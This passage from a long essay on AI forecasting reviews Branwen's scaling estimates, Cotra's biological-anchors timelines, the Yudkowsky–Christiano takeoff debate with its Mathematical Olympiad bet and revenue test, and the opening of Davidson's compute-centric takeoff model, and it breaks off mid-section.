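Branwen's calculation is better evidence about what determines these dates than about the dates themselves, because the small exponent turns a small error in the target loss into an enormous error in compute. If a person's loss were two-thirds of GPT-3's instead of half, matching it would take about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute. If it were two-fifths, matching it would take around 200 million times GPT-3's compute.

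Predictable scaling can also make advanced AI arrive sooner by encouraging investment. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that scaling laws "de-risk investments" because a developer can estimate a model's general performance before paying for it. Developers can't make a similar estimate when progress depends on an idea that hasn't been discovered yet.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave even odds that a key insight was missing. Suppose GPT-3 leads her to lower that probability to 20%. Because scaling offers a route to AGI that needs no new insight, she also raises her probability of early AGI if no insight is missing from 20% to 60%, the same as if one is missing. Without this second change, early AGI would have become less likely. Instead, its overall probability rises from 40% to 60%, while her probability of a sudden arrival falls from 50% to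 32%. A sudden arrival is now equally likely whether AGI comes early or late, so she can no longer infer anything about suddenness from the date.

This reasoning assumes that developers scale up steadily, but they may not. GPT-3 was a tenfold jump in size, and five months later Branwen could find no rival close to it. A developer with a large stock of unused computing power (a compute overhang) could make a bigger jump.

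### Smooth loss, uneven usefulness

Steady scaling is limited evidence for a gradual arrival, because the scaling laws describe average loss, while takeoff depends on what AI can do and how useful that is. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as steady figures for economic growth don't show the particular inventions behind it.

GPT-3's arithmetic is an example. The second-largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time, and other kinds of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full model got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones. Memorisation doesn't explain this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. The full model used about 14 times as much compute as the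 13-billion-parameter one, and the fitted curve predicts that this increase would lower the loss by only about 12%.

Average loss can hide abrupt gains in ability because each ability contributes so little to it. Branwen estimated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. The total loss at that stage of training is around 2 bits, so the improvement is less than 1%. If a model learns thousands of such skills abruptly, but at different scales, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Some of the jumps may come from measuring too few models, since *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compared more models and found smooth though steep curves.

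A smooth improvement in ability can produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Each improvement cuts the error rate tenfold, but the first takes the AI from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. An employer who can cheaply check each step would see a much more gradual change.

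Branwen's own account of intelligence also allows for a jump. He thought the last small reductions in loss would be the most valuable because they require the most reasoning. He compared them to the rare decisions that separate people from chimpanzees, who do many everyday things about as well as we do. On that view, a model could approach human-level prediction smoothly and still gain most of its economic value near the end.

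In her revised forecast, the forecaster assumed only a 20% chance of a sudden arrival if no insight is missing. If she raises that to 50% because of uneven usefulness, her overall probability of a sudden arrival becomes 56%, higher than it was before GPT-3, while her probability of early AGI stays at 60%.

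## Open Philanthropy's forecast from biological anchors (2020 to 2022)

Branwen had estimated in a footnote how much compute AGI needs and when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, addressed the same two questions in a report of more than 200 pages and asked for comments on it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

Cotra forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, or 20% to 30% a year. This target is close to AGI, though not the same, because the system she had in mind could do almost everything a remote worker can.

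### What it took to train a brain

The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Cotra therefore asked how much computation went into "training" it, and used the answer as a guide to what an AI would need with the algorithms of 2020. The question has no single answer, because one can count a person's early life or the whole of evolution. She gave weights to six answers, the biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide from a research group that measures trends in AI, gives these medians:

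| Anchor | What the AI's training has to match | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain's processing, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
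| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals' processing since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the lifetime anchor requires about 30,000 times as much.

Cotra gave that anchor little weight because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because such a low requirement would have meant that training runs like the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, already had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time.

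Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. Each multiplies a network's processing per second of experience by the number of training examples and the length of each example. That length is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company. Yudkowsky (2021), who attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, quotes its central values as 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 training updates. Multiplying these gives 10^29 FLOP with one-second examples and 3 × 10^33 with examples as long as a working day (30,000 seconds). Cotra used a wide range for each quantity, and her medium-horizon median was ten times higher than the second figure. She considered the horizon the largest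 source of uncertainty in the forecast.

### From compute to a date

Cotra used three trends to turn a FLOP requirement into a date. She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy.

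Take the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, and suppose algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years:

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $19 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $73 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $290 billion | $1 trillion, before the ceiling |

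The American economy was about $30 trillion in 2025, and one per cent of that is $300 billion. On this path, the training run becomes affordable in about 2045. The short-horizon figure gives about 2037 and the long-horizon figure about 2055. The long-horizon requirement is 100,000 times the short-horizon one, but the dates are only 18 years apart because everything else changes exponentially.

Weighting all the anchors gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chances in the next few years, when regulation or another bottleneck might hold AI back. She thought it probably understated them late in the century, when researchers would have had time to find an entirely different route.

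This was not a short timeline. It put transformative AI thirty years away, and later forecasters would come to regard 2050 as very late.

### New ideas as a steady discount

In Cotra's model, a new idea reduces the compute needed for training, rather than making possible something that no amount of compute could have achieved before. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, defended this assumption with the example of Go. A computer could in principle play the game by searching every possible sequence of moves, though it would need vastly more compute than exists. A good Go program therefore does something already possible in principle, but more efficiently, which is what algorithmic progress means in the model.

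An idea that cut the requirement a thousandfold overnight would equal 25 years of algorithmic progress at the rate in the example, but it would bring the date forward only from about 2045 to about 2036. No single idea of ordinary size can decide when transformative AI arrives. In the older argument, by contrast, finding one of two missing insights closed half the remaining gap.

As an exception, Cotra separately considered the chance of a "breakthrough" that would take training from impossible, or astronomically expensive, to broadly feasible. Such a breakthrough matters most if all six anchors are far too low, a possibility she gave a 10% chance. Otherwise, the absence of a key insight is an assumption of the model, so the dates it produces are not evidence that the assumption is right.

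No single idea decides the date, but the overall rate of new ideas affects it greatly, and this rate was the part of the forecast Cotra had studied least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods to a benchmark but couldn't tune them to a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

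The adjustment went in the wrong direction. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares the forecast with later measurements by Epoch AI and finds that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a yearly gain of about 30%. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computation were fairly close. Changing only the efficiency rate in the example above to threefold moves the date from 2045 to about 2032.

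### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic but argued that biological quantities don't constrain the date of AGI. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which a computer can draw 20 watts. He expected an AGI's use of computation to differ from a brain's as much as its use of electricity does.

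Yudkowsky also tested the assumption of steady algorithmic progress against the past. If algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years, a team using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo used. But in 2006 deep networks didn't work, and there was no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results. If we call the later advances a gain in efficiency, as Alexander does, the gain was far larger than sixteenfold and nobody could have predicted it from a trend. Yudkowsky thought that even a fairly small change within deep learning, not just a major new insight, could throw off the calculation if it saved more compute than the trend allowed for.

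He was also suspicious because Cotra's median was exactly thirty years after the date of her forecast. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always predict strong AI will arrive thirty years from when they make the forecast.

Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents from Open Philanthropy point out some tension in his position. If the anchors have nothing to do with when AGI will arrive, it is hard to see how he can know that they put the date too late. He conceded that the objection had some merit. He answered that the method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive and that, separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

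Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied later that month that the anchors are better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. He argued that by the time somebody can afford the brute-force route, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one. This argument can hold even if a better method replaces deep learning, but only if deep learning, or something like it, would work given enough compute. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He guessed that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, with decades of further research, was a strong contender.

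Karnofsky answered the point about 20 watts by saying that AI performance had systematically improved with more computation, and that he would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if performance had improved with power in the same way. He also did not think Platt's observation was damaging, because by both his own views and Yudkowsky's, "a few decades" had been a rather good forecast for the past few decades.

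Karnofsky's defence works for an upper bound, but Cotra had offered 2050 as a rough central estimate because she thought the reasons it might be too late and too early roughly balanced. If the anchors only show that AGI should come by about 2050, they give no reason to expect it that late.

Both sides got something right. AI kept improving with scale well past GPT-3, and Alexander judges that by early 2026 no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. He doesn't count the newer technique of giving a model more computing time on each question as one. But Yudkowsky was probably right that the forecast's dates were too late, though the main reason was faster progress within deep learning.

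### The 2022 update

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The new median was still 18 years away, slightly outside the range for a short timeline.

The most important change was in what Cotra thought AI would need to automate before it transformed the world. She had assumed it was science in general, but now thought that most of the work of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. If human researchers would take ten years to get from a certain point to an AI scientist, AI systems doing the same research ten times as fast would take one.

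A lower bar also made the anchors that required less compute more plausible. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the ability to learn difficult new skills efficiently, as a person learns a new branch of mathematics, which would require training on very long examples. She still saw little sign that developers could train this ability without a lot of compute, but an AI that only had to speed up AI research might manage without it, since programming offers plenty of training data and quick feedback. She also began to give explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

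She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this moves the forecast about four years earlier in the worked example. Investment was likely to rise as AI made money, and early AI systems might speed up research. Models had mastered some benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted. Deep learning had also kept improving, though she had already assumed in her model that it would.

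Chinchilla's recipe, by contrast, raised Cotra's estimate of the training requirement. Her model set the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data a network of that size needs, and Chinchilla's recipe calls for more. Readers found it odd that a more efficient way to train good models should delay AGI. The delay depends on the assumption that an AI has to be the size of a brain, and if it has to reach a certain level of performance instead, a better recipe brings the date closer.

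Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from rethinking what AI would have to do, while evidence from the intervening two years contributed less. None of it came from a belief that researchers were about to find a key insight. Cotra wrote that she did not expect a discontinuous jump from somebody stumbling on a deep core of intelligence. When a reader suggested that the ability to automate AI research was such a core, she answered that coding models already helped a little and would take over more of the work. She thought this might happen quickly, but she did not expect a long period in which little happened, followed by a sudden change.

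### The dispute of December 2025

Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety research, so its beliefs about AI timelines affected which work got money. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) alleged that the organisation and effective altruists in Oxford had held badly mistaken views on timelines and the risk of catastrophe, and that these views had controlled funding. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 centred on Cotra's date of 2050, and leaders who disagreed tended to expect AI even later. Staff had told him that her report represented the outlook behind funding decisions. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had held real power over grants or publicity before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and would not accept proof that the organisation had merely tolerated dissent.

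The charge against Oxford held up worst. The philosopher Toby Ord looked up a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each drew a probability curve for AGI without seeing the others'. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was 17 years away. The sample was small, and these people did not control Open Philanthropy's money, but six of the eight had median dates before 2050. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time, and that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

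In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, and that many staff had thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Another commenter, who had helped build Davidson's later model, said its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT.

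Yudkowsky has a better case about what Open Philanthropy promoted in public. Cotra's announcement warned that her conclusions were not yet the organisation's "institutional view", but in 2021 Karnofsky presented her work to a general audience in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found "most informative". His median was about 2060, which fits Yudkowsky's memory of which way the leaders dissented. Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports as honest attempts to reason in public, and thought the difference Yudkowsky described was real but overstated.

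Two commenters gave context for judging how good the forecast was. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had been forecasting a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, and put his own median for that at around 2045. Another commenter compared her with professional forecasters. Cotra had predicted billion-dollar training runs for 2025, while a group of forecasters with excellent records predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million and the largest run of 2050 only $300 million.

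Daniel Kokotajlo had praised Cotra's framework from the start as the right basis for any discussion of timelines, but argued that she had set the compute requirement too high. In the 2025 thread he recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each value he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as confirmation of his complaint, arguing that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people are starting from an intuition and then looking for values that fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that intuition plays a central part, but recalled that working with the model had changed his intuitions more than his intuitions had determined the values he chose.

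## The dispute over what smooth scaling says about takeoff (2021 to 2023)

In her forecast, Cotra assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would fall at a steady rate. Even if progress up to AGI were steady, AI could still change the world either suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in September 2021, mostly in long text chats. Both expected AI to surpass people eventually. They disagreed about how much AI would accomplish before then, and about whether the steady improvement of models like GPT-3 was evidence on that question.

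### Why Christiano expected AI to earn trillions first

Christiano had argued in his 2018 post that somebody would build a slightly worse AGI before a very powerful one. In the transcript that he and Yudkowsky published, he expected an industry to grow around these weaker systems, with AI becoming gradually more useful in each field until its output was comparable to people's. After that, he thought the speed of takeoff would depend on how long AI took to become twice as useful, which he guessed would be about a year rather than weeks. He put research spending in 2021 at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware. He expected this spending to reach trillions before AGI, and revenue probably to do the same.

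Because of all that spending, he expected nobody to leap far ahead. A newcomer can leap ahead in a neglected field because the easy improvements are still there, but if many firms have already spent trillions, they will have found them. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

His example was Codex, OpenAI's coding model, which he thought was not yet useful. He predicted that it would soon earn less than $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Growing at that rate from $10 million to $1 trillion a year takes almost 17 years, so such gradual growth fitted his long timeline.

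Yudkowsky thought the economy would not adopt most of what weaker AI could offer. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes far longer than design. An AI that could build houses would face the same planning laws as a human builder. He could imagine a company developing technology good enough for a true self-driving car, then ending the world a few years before regulators approved the car.

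He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly a little more slowly than the one that worked. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Cotra joined the later sessions. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, she answered that AI could bring huge gains in lightly regulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as chip design, software, manufacturing and logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips. Her answer is strong because these are the industries that produce more AI. Yudkowsky granted that AI speeding up the whole cycle of chip production would matter far more to takeoff than a rise in world output.

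### How far AlphaGo ran ahead of its trend

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He argued that it broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new to AI.

Christiano tried to measure how far AlphaGo and its successors had jumped ahead of the earlier trend in Go. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. (Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.) DeepMind rated AlphaGo's strongest successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put Go 11 years ahead of the trend. He deducted two years for the extra hardware the program used during play, and a little more because programs that play against themselves get inflated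 ratings. This gave seven to nine years, but his best guess was ten. He had first estimated about five, and he agreed that ten was "a lot bigger".

Ten years is also the threshold AI Impacts had used in its search for large jumps, so by Christiano's own estimate Go was at least a borderline case. He said the jump happened because hardly anybody had invested in Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. He thought it would be hard, but possible, to pull ahead like that in an industry already investing hundreds of billions.

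This explanation works if AGI comes from the part of the field that gets most of the investment, which Yudkowsky doubted. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with all spending on transport, and he thought a small team could likewise build the crucial AGI prototype while a trillion-dollar AI industry pursued a slightly wrong approach.

### What GPT-3 lacked

Christiano expected GPT-3's successors to improve smoothly to human-level intelligence as developers added layers, made routine fixes and perhaps changed the training objective. Yudkowsky expected at least one large change of architecture before they reached that level. He thought GPT-3 had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns but lacked a core of general reasoning, which more layers would not supply. He also thought GPT-3 was a poor example of smooth progress, since many abilities had seemed to appear all at once between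 GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano replied that GPT-3 had cost about a hundred times as much as GPT-2.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn the point about architecture into a prediction and failed. When Christiano listed possible changes, Yudkowsky classed several as large, but by that standard large changes were already arriving more than once a year. Christiano suggested looking at the size of the gain instead. He would count a new design as evidence for Yudkowsky if it improved an economically important model as much as a tenfold increase in size would, although he expected about one such innovation for each important task anyway.

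Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted human evolution much as they had interpreted GPT-3. Christiano guessed that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, had not become generally intelligent. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Christiano added that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, so whatever made larger brains worth having probably appeared before our ancestors separated from theirs. Yudkowsky agreed that about 95% of whatever that was should have been present by then, so the two disagreed less than their argument had suggested.

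Cotra found a clearer difference in how long each expected an AI to need to become vastly more capable if it improved itself without human help. A weak enough AI would never manage it. Yudkowsky expected that as soon as AI crossed some threshold, it would need only a fairly short time. Christiano expected that the first AIs able to do it would need an extremely long time, which would then perhaps halve each year. For most of that period, nobody would bother to leave an AI to improve itself alone, because human researchers would be faster.

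Christiano sketched a scenario in which human researchers double AI's output every year until AI catches up with them and takes over the research at the same speed. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on, so together they never take more than a year. He considered this the most extreme plausible fast takeoff, provided that earlier AI had not affected the physical economy, which he thought unlikely. His gradualism was therefore mainly a claim about how much AI would do before that last year.

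### Drawing the line afterwards

Yudkowsky complained that once something surprising has happened, somebody can find a measure on which it was right on schedule. He suspected Christiano of doing this with Go, because Christiano had first measured progress in handicap stones instead of Elo. Christiano answered that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also pointed to Hans Moravec's 1988 book, which gave two dates, about twenty years apart, for human-level hardware, one for a supercomputer and one for a personal computer. People later quoted the personal computer date as Moravec's forecast for AI, which made his record look better than Yudkowsky thought it was.

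*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of how a trend can be real but useless as a warning. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year, but nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Researchers later work out the right measure and find that the growth rate was the same in both years.

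Yudkowsky was right that a trend line drawn after the fact proves little. But by the same standard, AlphaGo is weak support for his own view, because he had not predicted its victory either. Expert forecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he had not disagreed with them at the time.

Christiano wanted predictions made in advance and offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose, including benchmark scores, wages and the income from coding models. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't say which trends would break, only that some of them would, so he would need to bet on a collection. Cotra pointed out that Christiano and Yudkowsky could count how many broke upwards, but they never agreed on terms. Yudkowsky did offer one weak prediction, that AI would pass through the human range faster and faster, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected this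 to take years rather than the decades it had taken in both games.

Other researchers disagreed about how much the history of technology can tell us about AGI. In a later discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed starting from how often technologies jump suddenly, perhaps 5% of the time, and then looking for anything special about AGI. Nuclear weapons depended on new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought the 5% was irrelevant. He argued that human intelligence has already taken over the world once, so anyone building something similar should reason from how intelligence works, not from the history of steam engines and telescopes.

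Shah said he was especially confident that AGI would not need anything like new physics if it came soon. His view reverses the old argument that if AGI came early, it would probably arrive suddenly. If AGI is only a few years away, researchers have little time to replace existing methods, so they will probably build it by scaling up systems similar to the ones they already have.

### Forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad

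In November 2021 the two men finally found a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. They differed over how likely AI was to be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. School students attempt six problems in the contest, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of being capable of gold by that date.

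Christiano's first estimate was 4%. He then looked through ten past contests and decided that a very impressive theorem-proving program would probably miss gold in four of them, might win it in another four and had a real chance in two. He raised his estimate to 8% that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold in it, and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem in any of those years. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records these figures and Yudkowsky's as their final forecasts. The two men were forecasting slightly different events, since Yudkowsky's allowed several months after the last contest.

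AI won gold in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and OpenAI announced its own. Both companies' models solved the same five problems but missed the sixth and hardest, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen that year. A commenter under Christiano's post noted that he had confirmed the gold.

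Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a factor of two. If AI had failed to win gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). But both men had thought gold unlikely, and Christiano wrote that neither had studied the question carefully. The result shows that Yudkowsky was less wrong about mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about who was right about takeoff.

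Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would make him expect transformative AI to arrive both sooner and more suddenly. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

An invented example shows why the medal is not evidence for one of those two possibilities over the other. A forecaster puts 60% on smooth progress and late AGI, 20% on smooth progress and early AGI, and 20% on jumpy progress and late AGI. She gives AI a 5% chance of gold by 2025 in the first case and 20% in each of the others. After AI wins gold, her probability for the first case falls to about 27%, and the other two each rise to about 36%, so they are still equally likely.

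The way AI reached gold is slightly more informative. Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal result in 2024, so there was at least one intermediate step, which fits fast, continuous progress better than a sudden jump. But an annual contest can't show much about the shape of a curve. Christiano had feared that a conventional theorem prover might win gold on an easy exam. OpenAI instead used a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the result had not relied on narrow methods built for the task.

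The contest was less useful than the medals suggest, even as a measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Models across a wide range of ability would have got the same score.

Christiano had also warned that the forecast did not test his main claim, which was that progress would be smooth in crowded, valuable fields. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* had lost track of what the disagreement was about, and recalled that people seemed to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano believed in both. The IMO gold was clearer evidence against his timeline than against his view that takeoff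 would be smooth.

### Christiano's revenue test

Christiano later proposed a test closer to his main claim, based on how much annual revenue AI generates before growth becomes explosive. The slow view predicts tens of trillions of dollars, while the fast view predicts less. Each new revenue level reached without explosive growth rules out some versions of the fast view.

He assumed that a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin in each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion of yearly revenue. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a fast takeoff, the first two are ruled out and two-thirds of the fast scenarios remain. Under the slow view, revenue is almost certain to pass $1 billion, so the evidence favours that view by a factor of 1 divided by 2/3, or 3/2.

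| Yearly revenue reached | Share of the range used | Factor favouring slow takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 3/2 | 60% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

The test cannot provide evidence for a fast takeoff until one happens, which Christiano accepted. Similarly, if one person predicts that the world will end at noon and another predicts that it will end at a random time before noon, the second prediction becomes less credible with every minute that passes without the world ending.

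He guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion two or three years later, or sooner. Revenue grew much faster. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Their combined revenue was equivalent to about $108 billion a year, just past the point at which Christiano's test favours slow takeoff by a factor of three.

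The two figures can't strictly be added together, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) reports that counting partner sales Anthropic's way had raised OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. The total also leaves out every other AI company. But the test uses factors of ten, so it is not sensitive to such differences. Even if the true figure were $50 billion, the factor would be 2.6.

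Yudkowsky had suggested a similar test based on spending. In 2021 he told Christiano and colleagues that an observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's picture once individual AGI projects cost more than $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion was perhaps twenty times more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. By November 2026 Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That money is spread over years and also pays for serving customers, but the total is far closer to the spending of the industry Christiano described than to the cost of a small team's prototype.

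### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who expected a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that did not yet exist, rejected the revenue test. He thought language models were not early versions of AGI, so his hypothesis implied nothing about how much they would earn. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which doesn't determine the half-life of tritium but doesn't imply that every half-life is equally likely either. He would forecast revenue from language models by looking at what they can do and how large their markets are.

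Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff can't be so neutral. If AI systems that Byrnes doesn't count as AGI transform the world first, that is a slow takeoff. So anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that such systems won't transform the world first. Byrnes accepted this implication. He expected language models to level off, perhaps with an effect comparable to the internet's. Christiano asked where they would level off, and why an impact of $1 trillion a year would be possible but $10 trillion impossible.

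Byrnes reasonably replied that the lower end of the range was too low. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and crude machine translation had been useful since the 1990s, so nobody sensible would have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. If the range starts at $1 billion, reaching $100 billion covers half of it on a log scale, and the factor falls from 3 to 2. Christiano conceded that the upper end could be $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, which gives a factor of 2.3 with his original lower bound. He also allowed that a believer in fast takeoff might put all the improbability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The revenue of 2026 gives such a person no reason to change their forecast.

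The factor of three is therefore an upper estimate, and it applies only to people whose fast-takeoff view is as vague as Christiano assumed. He had a stronger case for asking believers in a fast takeoff to say where they expect present systems to level off, because without an answer they can explain away any revenue lower than a transformed world would produce.

The test also measures how much AI does before growth explodes, but not how many years that takes. If revenue grew a hundredfold in about three years, it could pass through every level on Christiano's list and still leave people little time to adjust.

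The success of large models made Christiano more confident of a slow takeoff. It also raised from 25% to 50% his estimate of the chance that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. The old pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff had made that combination look unlikely. The Olympiad gold, as he had judged in advance, was evidence for AI that is both early and sudden. Whether early success points to a slow or a fast takeoff therefore depends on whether AI was already widely useful along the way.

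Christiano named one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about present systems, which was to have a very short timeline. If a different kind of AI reaches AGI within a few years, language models won't have time to transform the economy first, even if they could eventually have done so. Language model revenue was about $1 billion in 2023 and had grown roughly a hundredfold by late 2026. Another hundredfold rise at the same pace would take it past $10 trillion by about 2030, and AGI of Byrnes's kind would have to arrive before then to count as a fast takeoff on this test. If revenue grows more slowly or levels off, that AGI could arrive later and still count.

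## Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff (2023)

Christiano and Yudkowsky had debated takeoff mostly by analogy, and neither had calculated how many years it would take. Tom Davidson attempted that calculation at Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute transformative AI needs, with small adjustments, and added the effect of AI doing part of the research on its successors. He presented a draft in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* and published the finished version in June. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can run his Full Takeoff Model with their own numbers.

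### A distance divided by a speed

The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

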